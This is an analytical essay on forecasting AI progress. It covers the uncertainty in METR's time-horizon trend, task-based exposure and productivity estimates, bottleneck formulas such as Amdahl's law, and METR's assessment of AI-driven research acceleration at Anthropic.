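METR's original 95% interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR calculates such intervals by redrawing the task families, tasks and attempts at random thousands of times and refitting the curve each time. In the note for METR, the writer said they had no idea whether the true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. If the horizon grew eightfold, the two ends of the interval would become about 15 and 163 hours, a wider spread than the choice between the three doubling times produces.

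The long tasks added in Time Horizon 1.1 narrowed the interval, lowering its upper end from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But people had completed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks under timed conditions, and researchers estimated the length of the other 26.

Better models soon reached the limit of what the improved suite could measure. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks in METR's data with estimated lengths above 8 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved 14 of them at least once, but only four reliably. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on that suite, so a measurement of 40 hours would have meant very little before November.

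With so little data at the long end, the choice of statistical method starts to matter. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting that had inflated recent models' 50% horizons by making the curves too shallow. The correction lowered them by up to 20%. METR then tried other changes, using Opus 4.6 as the main test case:

| Change to the analysis of Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
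| None | 11 h 59 min |
| Treat every task under 15 minutes as solved | about 9 h |
| Correct for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Leave out tasks that are public | 7 h 11 min |
| Leave out public tasks and correct for errors in length | 5 h 20 min |

The second row is odd because the model's record improves but its 50% horizon falls. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. When a model fails a few of them, the fitted curve becomes shallower and reaches 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve is steeper, so the 50% horizon falls by a quarter and the 80% horizon nearly doubles to over 2 hours.

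Errors in task lengths also inflate the longest horizons. METR estimates that 80% of individual human timings fall within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of 4. Many of the tasks with the longest recorded lengths are therefore probably shorter than recorded. To correct for this, METR added extra noise to the task lengths, measured how much the horizon rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise. METR considers the result very rough and can't rule out any reduction in the horizon between 0 and 60%.

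METR attributes most of the drop from removing public tasks to a handful of machine-learning optimisation tasks, a kind of work Opus 4.6 is especially good at. This explanation seems reasonable, and it means that a few tasks can move a headline number by 40%. The drop might also suggest that the model had seen the answers in training, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the task information.

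These changes mostly lower the 50% horizon, but other reasonable changes raise it. METR ignores failed human attempts, but if someone gives up after 6 hours, that is some evidence that the task takes longer than 6 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that counting those failures raises horizons by 28–47%.

METR's general reply is that the alternative estimates mostly stay inside the published intervals. Even the lowest figure in the table falls just inside, since the interval for Opus 4.6 starts at 5.3 hours. These errors also affect forecasts less than their size suggests. If a horizon is half what METR reported, every later milestone arrives one doubling time later, or about four months.

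### How well the growth rate is known

An error that changes all task lengths by the same factor does not affect the growth rate. If every task took people twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon would double and the trend line would move up without getting steeper. Errors from the choice of tasks also tend to shift all models' horizons together, since an easier set of tasks raises every model's measured horizon. This is why Kwa and colleagues were more confident in the growth rate than in any one model's horizon.

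ErnestScribbler's reanalysis supports them. It includes the uncertainty in how long humans take in the final result, and the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Errors that grow with task length affect the slope more. Suppose measured horizons rise from 1 hour to 40 hours in 19 months, which is 5.3 doublings, or one every 3.6 months. If researchers had overestimated the length of the long tasks by a factor of two but got the short ones right, the horizon would really have risen to 20 hours, doubling every 4.4 months.

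The METR note credits the author's colleague Tom Cunningham with raising this problem about the apparent acceleration in 2025. Its author defends the long-run trend by arguing that task lengths in the suite span a factor of about 10,000, so even an error of this kind would barely change the slope. This is a good defence of the trend since 2019, but a much weaker one of the recent doubling time, which depends on a shorter range of horizons and on exactly those tasks that people rarely timed.

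Bias in how METR assigned tasks to human testers could have the opposite effect. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled testers, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and true growth would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

When Kwa and colleagues applied the method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software, they found that time horizons doubled about every 70 days. That is roughly half the doubling time they found for 2024 models on their own tasks. They suspect the difference comes from the benchmark's time labels, which estimate how long someone who already knows the code would need. These labels may be too short, especially for the easy tasks, which would make the trend line too steep.

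Nguyen and Fithian question a different assumption, that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, replacing the straight line relating difficulty to the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve shared by all the systems. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The curve also predicts results on held-out tasks better than the straight line does.

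They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their curve affects how to read the chart. On Time Horizon 1.1, the horizon rose from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or about four doublings. Three of those fall in the flat stretch of the curve, where a small gain in ability was enough to double the horizon, so the chart probably exaggerates how much models improved between 2023 and early 2025. The rise from 1 hour to a working week falls on the steeper part, where each doubling reflects a larger gain, at least up to the longest tasks in their data.

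Together, these checks put the recent doubling time at roughly 3 to 5 months. The older figure of 7 months still describes the average since 2019, but it is too long to use as a forecast for the next year or two unless progress slows.

### Will the line stay straight?

A straight line is only one way to extend the data on METR's chart. Growth could follow an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off. It could also be faster than exponential, with each doubling taking less time than the one before.

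METR gives two reasons for using an exponential. First, an exponential fitted the data in its 2025 paper much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Second, METR has seen no slowdown, so anyone fitting an S-curve has data only from its early part, where tiny differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. This is a good reason not to predict a particular ceiling, but it isn't evidence that there is no ceiling.

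It is hard to tell from the past data which path the trend will take, as the three curves below illustrate. All three pass through a task length of 40 hours now. The first is an S-curve with a ceiling of 400 hours and an early doubling time of 3.6 months. The second doubles every 3.6 months throughout. In the third, the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before.

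| Shape of growth | A year ago | Now | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve | 4.4 hours | 40 hours | 210 hours | 370 hours |
| Exponential | 4.0 hours | 40 hours | 400 hours | 4,000 hours |
| Faster than exponential | 6.1 hours | 40 hours | 580 hours | 55,000 hours |

The curves' figures for a year ago are all well within METR's interval for Opus 4.5. Their figures for next year differ by less than a factor of 3, which would be hard to detect with error bars as wide as past ones. After two years, though, the S-curve predicts tasks that would take a person about two months, while the third curve predicts tasks that would take about 27 working years. A forecaster who needs a two-year answer therefore has to choose a curve for reasons other than how well it fits past measurements.

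One argument for the third shape is that if an AI could do everything people can do, there would be no task length at which it fails and people succeed, so its horizon would be infinite. An exponential never reaches infinity, so if such an AI ever arrives, growth must at some point become faster than exponential. The note for METR calls this a good argument but says there is little data on how sharply the curve would bend, and it gives no date for when the bend would begin.

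The case for a slowdown is based on training budgets. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January update, puts recent growth at tenfold a year, a doubling time of 3.6 months. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task, takes up a sizeable share of spending on compute. A developer can increase spending on reinforcement learning much faster than the whole budget grows while it is a small part of that budget, but not once it is a large part. The November figure shows no slowdown yet, though the predicted period doesn't end for another year.

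### When a long task is really many short ones

Even if the trend continues, the time horizon may stop being a meaningful measure, and Cotra doubts that it holds up beyond about 100 hours. As AI Productivity summarises the argument, a month-long software project is usually dozens of smaller tasks rather than one continuous one, and several AI agents can work on them at the same time. An AI that fails at any single task longer than a few days might still finish the project if it can divide the work sensibly and fit the results together.

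Under METR's definition, a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. A long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand. Real projects lie between these extremes, and nobody has a rule for determining how far a project can be divided into shorter tasks.

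How much this matters depends on whether someone can check the pieces. Suppose a project has 20 pieces, and an AI gets each one right 80% of the time. If nobody checks the pieces and one bad piece ruins the project, the chance of success is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. If an automatic test catches every failure and the AI gets three independent tries at each piece, still with an 80% chance on each try, its chance of getting a piece right rises to 99.2%, and the project's chance of success rises to about 85%.

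Cotra's examples are consistent with this. AI agents have written a web browser and a C compiler, which translates C code into machine instructions, and have ported a large game, all jobs that would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than a naive reading of the agents' measured horizons would have suggested. Each job had a very precise specification, so an agent could test its work as it went. Models also do worse on METR's newest judgement tasks, which lack such tests. AI may therefore be much further from doing months of work without such tests than the number of hours implies.

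Very long tasks also differ from METR's in how people do them. METR's earlier tasks are all self-contained, whereas most months-long work involves other people. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI can stand in for an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole job alone. According to the note for METR, METR's data can't show which, because none of its tasks involved repeated exchanges with a person.

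Measuring how long such tasks take people also requires many hours of human work. METR typically has about four people attempt each task. For a single 160-hour task, that would take 640 hours, a quarter of all the human testing time in the 2025 paper, and some of the four would probably fail. As horizons grow from weeks to months, researchers will have to estimate more of the task times instead of measuring them.

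## How is a forecast built from separate tasks?

The task-by-task estimates in a bottom-up forecast can come from descriptions of the tasks, from grading AI's output on a large sample of them, or from reasoning about what makes a task hard for a machine.

### Rating a list of tasks

Most task inventories start with O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database of about a thousand occupations and the tasks in each. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, used people and GPT-4 to rate its 19,265 tasks. A task counted as "exposed" if a large language model would at least halve the time a worker needs, with no loss of quality. By this test, about 15% of tasks were exposed to a language model alone, and 47–56% once the raters allowed for software built on one. Eloundou and colleagues did not predict when any of this would happen, and warned that their ratings would miss later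 progress.

The economist Daron Acemoglu, in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), turned these ratings into a ten-year forecast, which first circulated in 2024. It relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, under which the gain in productivity is roughly the share of the economy affected times the average cost saving there. In rounded numbers, the calculation goes like this:

1. About 20% of tasks, weighted by wages, are exposed to AI.
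2. Only 23% of those are worth automating, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks.
3. AI saves about 30% of the labour cost of these tasks. Labour is about half of their total cost, so the total saving is about 15%.
4. The gain is 4.6% × 15% ≈ 0.7% over the whole decade.

Erdil gets 0.8% from the same inputs, because a 15% cut in costs means 17.6% more output per dollar (1/0.85). *Forecasting AI-Era Productivity* (2026) gives Acemoglu's published figure as no more than 0.71%.

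The multiplication is fine, but the inputs describe AI at about the time of the estimate, while the result covers a decade of change. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, not language models. The first row below uses Acemoglu's inputs, and the others illustrate how the result changes with different inputs.

| Tasks AI can do | Share worth automating | Cost saving | Gain over ten years |
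|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 15% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 23% | 15% | 1.7% |
| 50% | 80% | 15% | 6% |
| 50% | 80% | 30% | 12% |

The second row requires only the add-on software that Eloundou and colleagues already had in mind in 2023, not better models. Erdil considers 0.8% a reasonable estimate if the technology is just "LLMs, but better", but expects AI to gain many abilities over ten years that it now lacks entirely. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues more broadly that Acemoglu's paper claims to cover AI's whole economic impact but omits the most important channels.

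Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, reran the formula, allowing for models to improve, and got about 20%. In the experiment, more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did short professional tasks, either unaided or with one of 13 language models. Access to AI raised their base earnings per minute, which mostly reflect speed, by 81%. Each year of model progress cut task time by a further 8%. If that continues for five years, to the middle of the decade, the productivity gain is 1.813/0.92⁵ − 1 ≈ 175%. Merali multiplied this by an exposed share of 19.9% and a labour share of 57% to get the 20%.

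The result is about 28 times Acemoglu's, but improving models account for only a factor of 2.2. The larger starting effect adds a factor of 3, and assuming that automation is always profitable, which removes the 23% multiplier, adds a factor of 4.3. Merali also uses a productivity gain where the formula calls for a cost saving. Producing 175% more per hour cuts a task's labour cost by 64%, and using that figure lowers the total to about 7%. This is still ten times Acemoglu's estimate, even though Merali kept the list of exposed tasks fixed.

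The list is also uncertain at any one date. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* uses Acemoglu's framework and the same ratings, but counts a whole job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities, which makes about 42% of jobs exposed. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave three recent models the same instructions and found that their average ratings differed by a factor of 3.6. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* reports that the share of the average job's tasks that AI could affect ranged from 14% to 51%, depending on the model. Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini 2.5 ranked them much lower. Putting 14% and 51% into Acemoglu's formula gives gains of 0.5% and 1.8%, so the choice of rater alone can matter more than several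 years of progress.

Researchers have found ways to make the ratings more consistent. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, found that changing only a model's randomness setting altered more than 20% of its labels. Supplying news reports and research abstracts about what AI can do reduced that to below 1.6%. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) uses seven rating models and calibrates their scores against records of how people use Claude. This calibration should make the scores more accurate about the present, but it also ties them more closely to what AI does now, which makes them less suitable for a ten-year forecast. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Exposure Scores* that even updated scores are signals rather than forecasts.

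### Grading AI on thousands of tasks

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, had workers grade AI's answers. They started with the 63% of O\*NET tasks for which GPT-4 estimated that a language model would cut the time needed by at least 10%. GPT-5 wrote short examples of each task that included all the necessary information, and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered in up to 700 words. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation then graded five answers to an example, without being told that AI had written them. On the 9-point scale, 7 means the answer is just good enough for a manager to accept without edits, 8 means it matches an average worker's, and 9 means it is better than that.

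The July 2026 version of the study covers 6,648 tasks and 60,845 grades. Across all models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, 50% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9. Success fell only slightly as tasks got longer. The fitted curve for a score of at least 7 is

log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(task length in minutes)

which gives these success rates:

| Task length | Predicted success |
|---|---|
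| 10 minutes | 68% |
| 1 hour | 63% |
| 10 hours | 57% |
| 100 hours | 50% |

On this curve, making a task ten times longer lowers a 60% success rate to 53%. When Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to METR's 2025 data, it was four times as steep, so the same increase in length would lower 60% to 34%. A steep curve means progress comes as a crashing wave, in which tasks of a certain length go from almost certain failure to almost certain success within a short time. A flat curve means a rising tide, in which success improves gradually on tasks of every length. Mertens and colleagues found a rising tide in nearly every kind of work, and newer models improved by about the same amount on short tasks as on long ones.

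For the best models, success on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The study also estimates that the task length models can handle doubles every 2.7 months. This is faster than METR's 3.6 months, but it mostly reflects how little success rates fall as tasks get longer. Doubling a task's length lowers the success rate by only about 2 percentage points, so a model that gains 2 points has "doubled" the length it can handle. The first version of the study, which Mertens and colleagues released in the spring with far fewer grades, put the doubling time at 3.8 months, but the yearly gain in success rates hardly changed between the versions (8–11 points, then 8–10). Mertens and colleagues are right to prefer success rates as a measure of progress.

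If the trend continues, Mertens and colleagues expect success rates on most of these tasks to reach 88–97% by 2030 at the "just good enough" standard, and 78–91% at the "better than an average worker" standard. The calculation can be approximated by hand. Going from 60% to 70% in five quarters raises the log-odds by about 0.35 a year. Another four and a half years at that rate would raise 70% to about 92%, and half that rate would raise it to about 84%. They treat their projection as an upper bound because they doubt compute can keep growing as fast as it has.

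These success rates cover only a favourable part of each job. The study left out the tasks that GPT-4 had screened out, and the prompts supplied information that a worker would often have to find. The models also did not have to open files or deal with other people. The 69% success rate for installation, maintenance and repair therefore covers the written side of that work, not physical tasks such as fixing a boiler.

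The format probably also explains much of the disagreement with METR. Subject matter alone can't explain it, because the slope Mertens and colleagues found for computer and mathematical occupations is −0.29, almost the same as for all work. They suggest the difference may lie in the kind of task, since METR's tasks are mostly software and research problems with definite answers. Workers said the examples in the computer and mathematical group took 20 hours on average, yet a model had to produce only a few hundred words for a grader to read. A plausible plan for a 20-hour job may satisfy that grader, whereas METR's scoring programs check whether the finished product works.

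The Remote Labor Index, which Lund and colleagues describe, tests AI agents on real remote-work projects. When it came out in 2025, the best agents completed 2.5% of the projects acceptably. Both results can be correct, since finishing a client's project takes much more than writing a passable answer about one part of it.

### Reasoning about difficulty

When AI fails at a task almost every time, there is no useful trend to extend, so Erdil proposes that forecasters ask how hard the task is in itself. Otherwise they tend to assume that future AI will be good at whatever resembles what it already does, a mistake Erdil also finds in Frey and Osborne's 2013 forecast of which jobs computers could take over. For tasks that AI already does with some competence, Erdil recommends extrapolation, which is often the more reliable guide to how fast it will improve.

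Erdil starts by comparing AI with the human brain. Developers can already match the brain in computing power and, for most tasks, in data, but not in how well it learns. Until they find an equally good learning algorithm, AI should improve soonest on tasks with enough data to make up for a worse algorithm and with reward signals that are easy to obtain. For example, a computer can test code in seconds, so a model can practise on millions of examples. But finding out whether a company chose the right strategy may take years, and even then people may disagree.

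*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) builds an index by having a language model rate how well reinforcement learning could teach each of 17,951 tasks, rather than how well AI can do them now. Tasks that need a physical body, 44% of the total, score zero. The model scores the rest from 1 to 10 on eight criteria, including how easily someone can verify success, how easily software can simulate the setting, and how quickly feedback arrives. Data entry keyers rank near the top and dishwashers at the bottom. Power plant operators score high on this index but low on older exposure ratings, and the reverse is true of chief executives and musicians.

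The index averages the eight marks and rescales the result to 0–100. Averaging can hide a fatal obstacle. A task with 8 on seven criteria but 1 on verification would score 68, close to the average for tax preparers (71), yet its high marks may not matter much if nobody can tell a good result from a bad one. The index also includes no dates, so it can suggest which tasks AI will be able to do first but not when.

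#### Moravec's paradox

A different argument about the order starts from *Moravec's paradox*, the observation that things people find easy can be very hard for machines, and the reverse. Erdil (2024) notes in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, a task that is hard for people. Machines took until the 2010s to match people at drawing a box around each cat in a photograph, which people find easy.

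Erdil argues that natural selection had hundreds of millions of years to refine perception and movement, so the brain's algorithms for these are extremely good. It had very little time to work on algebra or scientific reasoning, so people are probably rather inefficient at these and easier for a machine to beat. Erdil therefore expects AI to reach human level first on tasks where it has the largest advantage in data and the smallest disadvantage in algorithms, with science well ahead of most physical work. In Eloundou and colleagues' ratings, however, jobs that rely heavily on science skills were *less* exposed. These ratings are compatible with Erdil's view if science was beyond the models of 2023 but is not intrinsically very hard for AI.

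*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal) applies Moravec's paradox to about 19,000 O\*NET tasks. It scores each task on how much human performance varies, how much tacit knowledge the task needs, how abundant the data are, and how far current algorithms fall short. On this index, management, engineering and science were the most exposed fields, and maintenance, agriculture and construction were the least.

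The grades collected by Mertens and colleagues suggest a different order within written work. Models succeeded on 56% of management tasks and 55% of science tasks, compared with 69% for installation, maintenance and repair. Management tasks were longer, but on the fitted curve, length explains only about 3 of the 13 points between management and maintenance. This is compatible with Schaal's low scores for maintenance, which presumably come from its physical side. Together, the results suggest that the paradox is more useful for separating desk work from physical work than for ranking kinds of desk work.

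*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* argues that nobody has properly tested the paradox and that it has no predictive power. The usual examples are selective. Adding two small numbers is easy for people and machines alike, and predicting next year's share prices is hard for both, but people leave out such cases because they aren't paradoxical. To test the paradox fairly, researchers would draw tasks at random, rate their difficulty for people in advance, and then record when AI managed each one. Until someone does that, the evolutionary argument supports little more than an expectation that robots will lag behind chatbots.

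#### The 10% estimate

Erdil also uses the brain to estimate when AI will reach human level. The missing learning algorithm can't be very large, because whatever evolution built into the brain had to fit in the genome, which holds less than 100 megabytes of relevant information. Finding it can't have taken more than about 10⁴⁵ FLOP, because physics limits how much useful computation could have happened during evolution.

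Erdil estimated that people had used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ FLOP in total on developing AI by March 2025, and that this total would grow about a thousandfold by 2030. Suppose the amount needed to find a good enough algorithm is equally likely to fall in any factor of ten between what people have already used and 10⁴⁵. Starting from 10³⁰, there are 15 factors of ten left to search, and developers will cover 3 of them by 2030. The chance of finding the algorithm by then is 3/15, or 20%. Erdil halves this to 10% in case the model is wrong.

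The table shows what happens when one assumption changes at a time.

| Assumption | Chance by 2030 | After halving |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil's figures, starting from 10³⁰ | 20% | 10% |
| Start from 10²⁶ | 16% | 8% |
| Total compute grows only a hundredfold | 13% | 7% |
| Upper limit of 10⁴¹, Cotra's figure for evolution | 27% | 14% |
| Upper limit of 10³⁵ | 60% | 30% |

The estimate changes little with errors in the amount of computing already used. Most AI computing may go into training and running known algorithms rather than searching for new ones. Even if only 1% of it counts as search, the starting point drops from 10³⁰ to 10²⁸ and the chance before halving is still 18%.

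The upper limit matters more, and so does the assumption that every factor of ten is equally likely. Little evidence supports either. Evolution searched blindly, whereas engineers can reason about what to try next, so they may need far less computation than 10⁴⁵ FLOP. Or a good algorithm may depend on insights that computing power doesn't provide, so the thousandfold growth could achieve little. The halving is also a guess, and it affects the answer as much as anything else in the calculation.

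Erdil thinks the true chance is significantly higher than 10%, because developers don't have to match the brain's algorithm. They can use a worse one and make up for it with more computation, and they can spread the cost of training over millions of copies of the model. This is a good reason to estimate above 10%, but 10% isn't a firm minimum, since the equal-likelihood assumption could be too generous. The calculation works best as an argument against putting the chance near zero. It doesn't depend on any particular task, so a forecaster can't use it to predict the order in which AI will master tasks, such as whether it will run a laboratory before a kitchen.

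The boundary in Erdil's division of labour is also unclear. When AI scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, it could do a few projects, but forecasters had only one set of results and no trend to extend. Difficulty analysis could identify the likely obstacles, but not how long each would take to remove. The "benchmarks and gaps" method is meant to estimate those times by extending a benchmark trend and then adding a delay for each thing the benchmark leaves out.

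### What makes a good task list

*Coverage* means that the list includes everything the job requires, in the right proportions. If AI can do three of an employee's four tasks but the fourth takes 70% of the time, counting tasks gives 75% and weighting them by time gives 30%. Mouchel and colleagues therefore use time shares derived from surveys of workers. Weighting can't correct for work missing from the list, such as knowing which colleague to ask or noticing that a client is unhappy. Eloundou and colleagues conceded that if a list of tasks is not a valid description of most work, their analysis would "largely be invalidated". The list can also go out of date as the job changes. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) points out that a rating for a task that has disappeared from the job gives no information about the worker's risk.

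Independence matters because adding up tasks treats each as a separate piece of evidence. Suppose a job has ten tasks, and a forecaster gives AI an 80% chance of mastering each by 2030. If the tasks are independent, the chance of mastering all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If all ten depend on the same missing ability, the chance is still 80%. Criteria can also overlap. In Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's index, a single underlying factor accounts for 69% of the variation in the eight marks, so a high score on all eight is much weaker evidence than eight independent high marks would be. Tasks can also depend on each other in production, in which case savings on some may be worth little until AI can do the others.

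*Checkable success* means two people could agree on whether AI has done the task. An exposure rating doesn't meet this test because the rater only imagines how much time AI would save. Grades from experienced workers are better, though a grader who only reads an answer may not notice that it wouldn't work in practice. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, a researcher instead lists specific tasks from the job, such as rebuilding the web interface for an economic model with more than forty parameters, and gives a probability that AI will complete each by a stated date. A task counts as complete only if the researcher would want to use the result. This standard is personal, and a handful of tasks can't represent an economy, but the researcher can run each task again on the stated date to check the forecast.

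## How far can a few hard tasks hold back the rest?

A forecaster who knows which tasks AI can do still has to work out how much faster the whole job goes. Suppose AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. A job that used to take one day now takes (1 − *p*) days for the unchanged work and *p*/*s* days for the rest, so

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. It gives the following speed-ups for the whole job:

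| Share of the work AI speeds up | AI is 10 times faster | AI is 100 times faster | AI is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Nine tenths | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If AI can do only half the work, making the AI faster soon helps very little, while extending it to more of the work helps much more. As AI speeds up part of the work, the rest takes a growing share of the total time. If nine tenths of the work goes ten times faster, the other tenth takes 53% of the new total time.

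The same formula implies a jump in speed when AI learns the last tasks. If AI does nine tenths of the work 100 times faster, the whole job goes 9.2 times faster. If AI then learns to do the last tenth just as fast, the whole job goes 100 times faster than it did without AI. So a forecaster who expects bottlenecks to keep progress slow should also expect it to speed up sharply once AI can do the last hard tasks.

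Unreliable steps limit a job in a similar way. If a project has ten steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, the whole project succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). If one of the steps succeeds only half the time, the project's chance falls to 32%, and perfecting the other nine would raise it only to 50%. Testing and retrying help, as with the 20-piece project described earlier. Three tries at the weak step bring the project's chance back up to 55%.

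### Working around the slow task

The speed-up formula assumes that a job needs its tasks in fixed proportions, but people can often change the mix. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) describes an AI researcher whose colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code. With AI writing the code, they try far more ideas. A team that can't tell which of ten ideas is best can now test all ten, so faster coding partly makes up for scarce judgement.

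Economists measure this flexibility with the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ. If coding becomes 1% cheaper relative to judgement and people respond by using 1% more coding relative to judgement, σ is 1. If they never change the mix, σ is 0. The speed-up formula then becomes

speed-up = ((1 − p) + p × s^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1))

where *p* is the share of time the faster tasks took at the start. When σ is 0 this is the original formula, and as σ approaches 1 it becomes *s* to the power *p*.

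| Elasticity (σ) | Half the work 10 times faster | Nine tenths 10 times faster | Half the work instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 4 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 7.9 | no limit |
| 2 | 5.5 | 9.1 | no limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, a task that AI can't do eventually limits how much the whole job can speed up, while at 1 or above there is no such limit. Forecasters can't easily distinguish these cases using early data, because a tenfold improvement in half the work speeds up the whole job by a factor of 2.3 at an elasticity of 0.5 and 3.2 at an elasticity of 1. They need to know the elasticity to forecast several years ahead, but may have little data to estimate it from.

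### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI R&D is a good test of the bottleneck argument because AI has sped up some parts of it enormously. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. The effect on the pace of AI progress is much harder to measure.

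METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside attempt. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, ending on 29 October. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. The data included scores for unreleased models, though METR did not ask to try those models. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free during the assessment.

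In the assessment, METR examined whether Anthropic's capabilities were growing faster than before, and how much of any change was due to AI. It measured growth with Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. As Brinsa points out, that interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

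Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, meaning those with a clear goal and a gradable result. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The shape of the rise is also uncertain. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, refitted METR's graph with a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.6 to 1.7 times the old rate. This also fits the points well. dprkay guesses that METR is right about the current pace, but that the speed-up was nearer 1.5 for much of 2026.

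METR's rough guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that means 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, AI contributes a factor of 2^0.8 ≈ 1.7, which matches the figure Lifland and colleagues calculated. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. By dprkay's count, two of the eleven researchers METR quoted mentioned hiring, and one of those two called it the biggest factor.

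Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That is the most important finding for anyone who expects bottlenecks to slow progress, but readers have to rely almost entirely on METR's word for it.

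Anthropic's own figures were close to METR's. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR calls it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July. Some acceleration therefore looks well supported, but the factor of 2 is less certain, and how much of it is due to AI is even less certain.

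### Why twelve times faster can mean twice as fast

In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Brinsa rightly warns against treating this as the speed-up for the company as a whole. If tasks must be done in fixed proportions, a 12-fold speed-up on 55% of the work doubles the overall pace, though this calculation leaves out computing power.

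Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's doubling. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence. The calculation has three steps:

1. Better algorithms and more training compute both raise capabilities. If they used to contribute equally and compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3.
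2. Finding better algorithms takes labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and the elasticity between them is 1, tripling the pace through labour alone requires nine times the labour (3²). The full range is 4 to 9.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed to sustain it keeps rising. Cotra's guess for today is about 10.

This is close to the staff's 12, which Cotra finds surprising given how rough both numbers are. The agreement is weaker than it looks because an equally reasonable assumption about compute changes the answer a lot.

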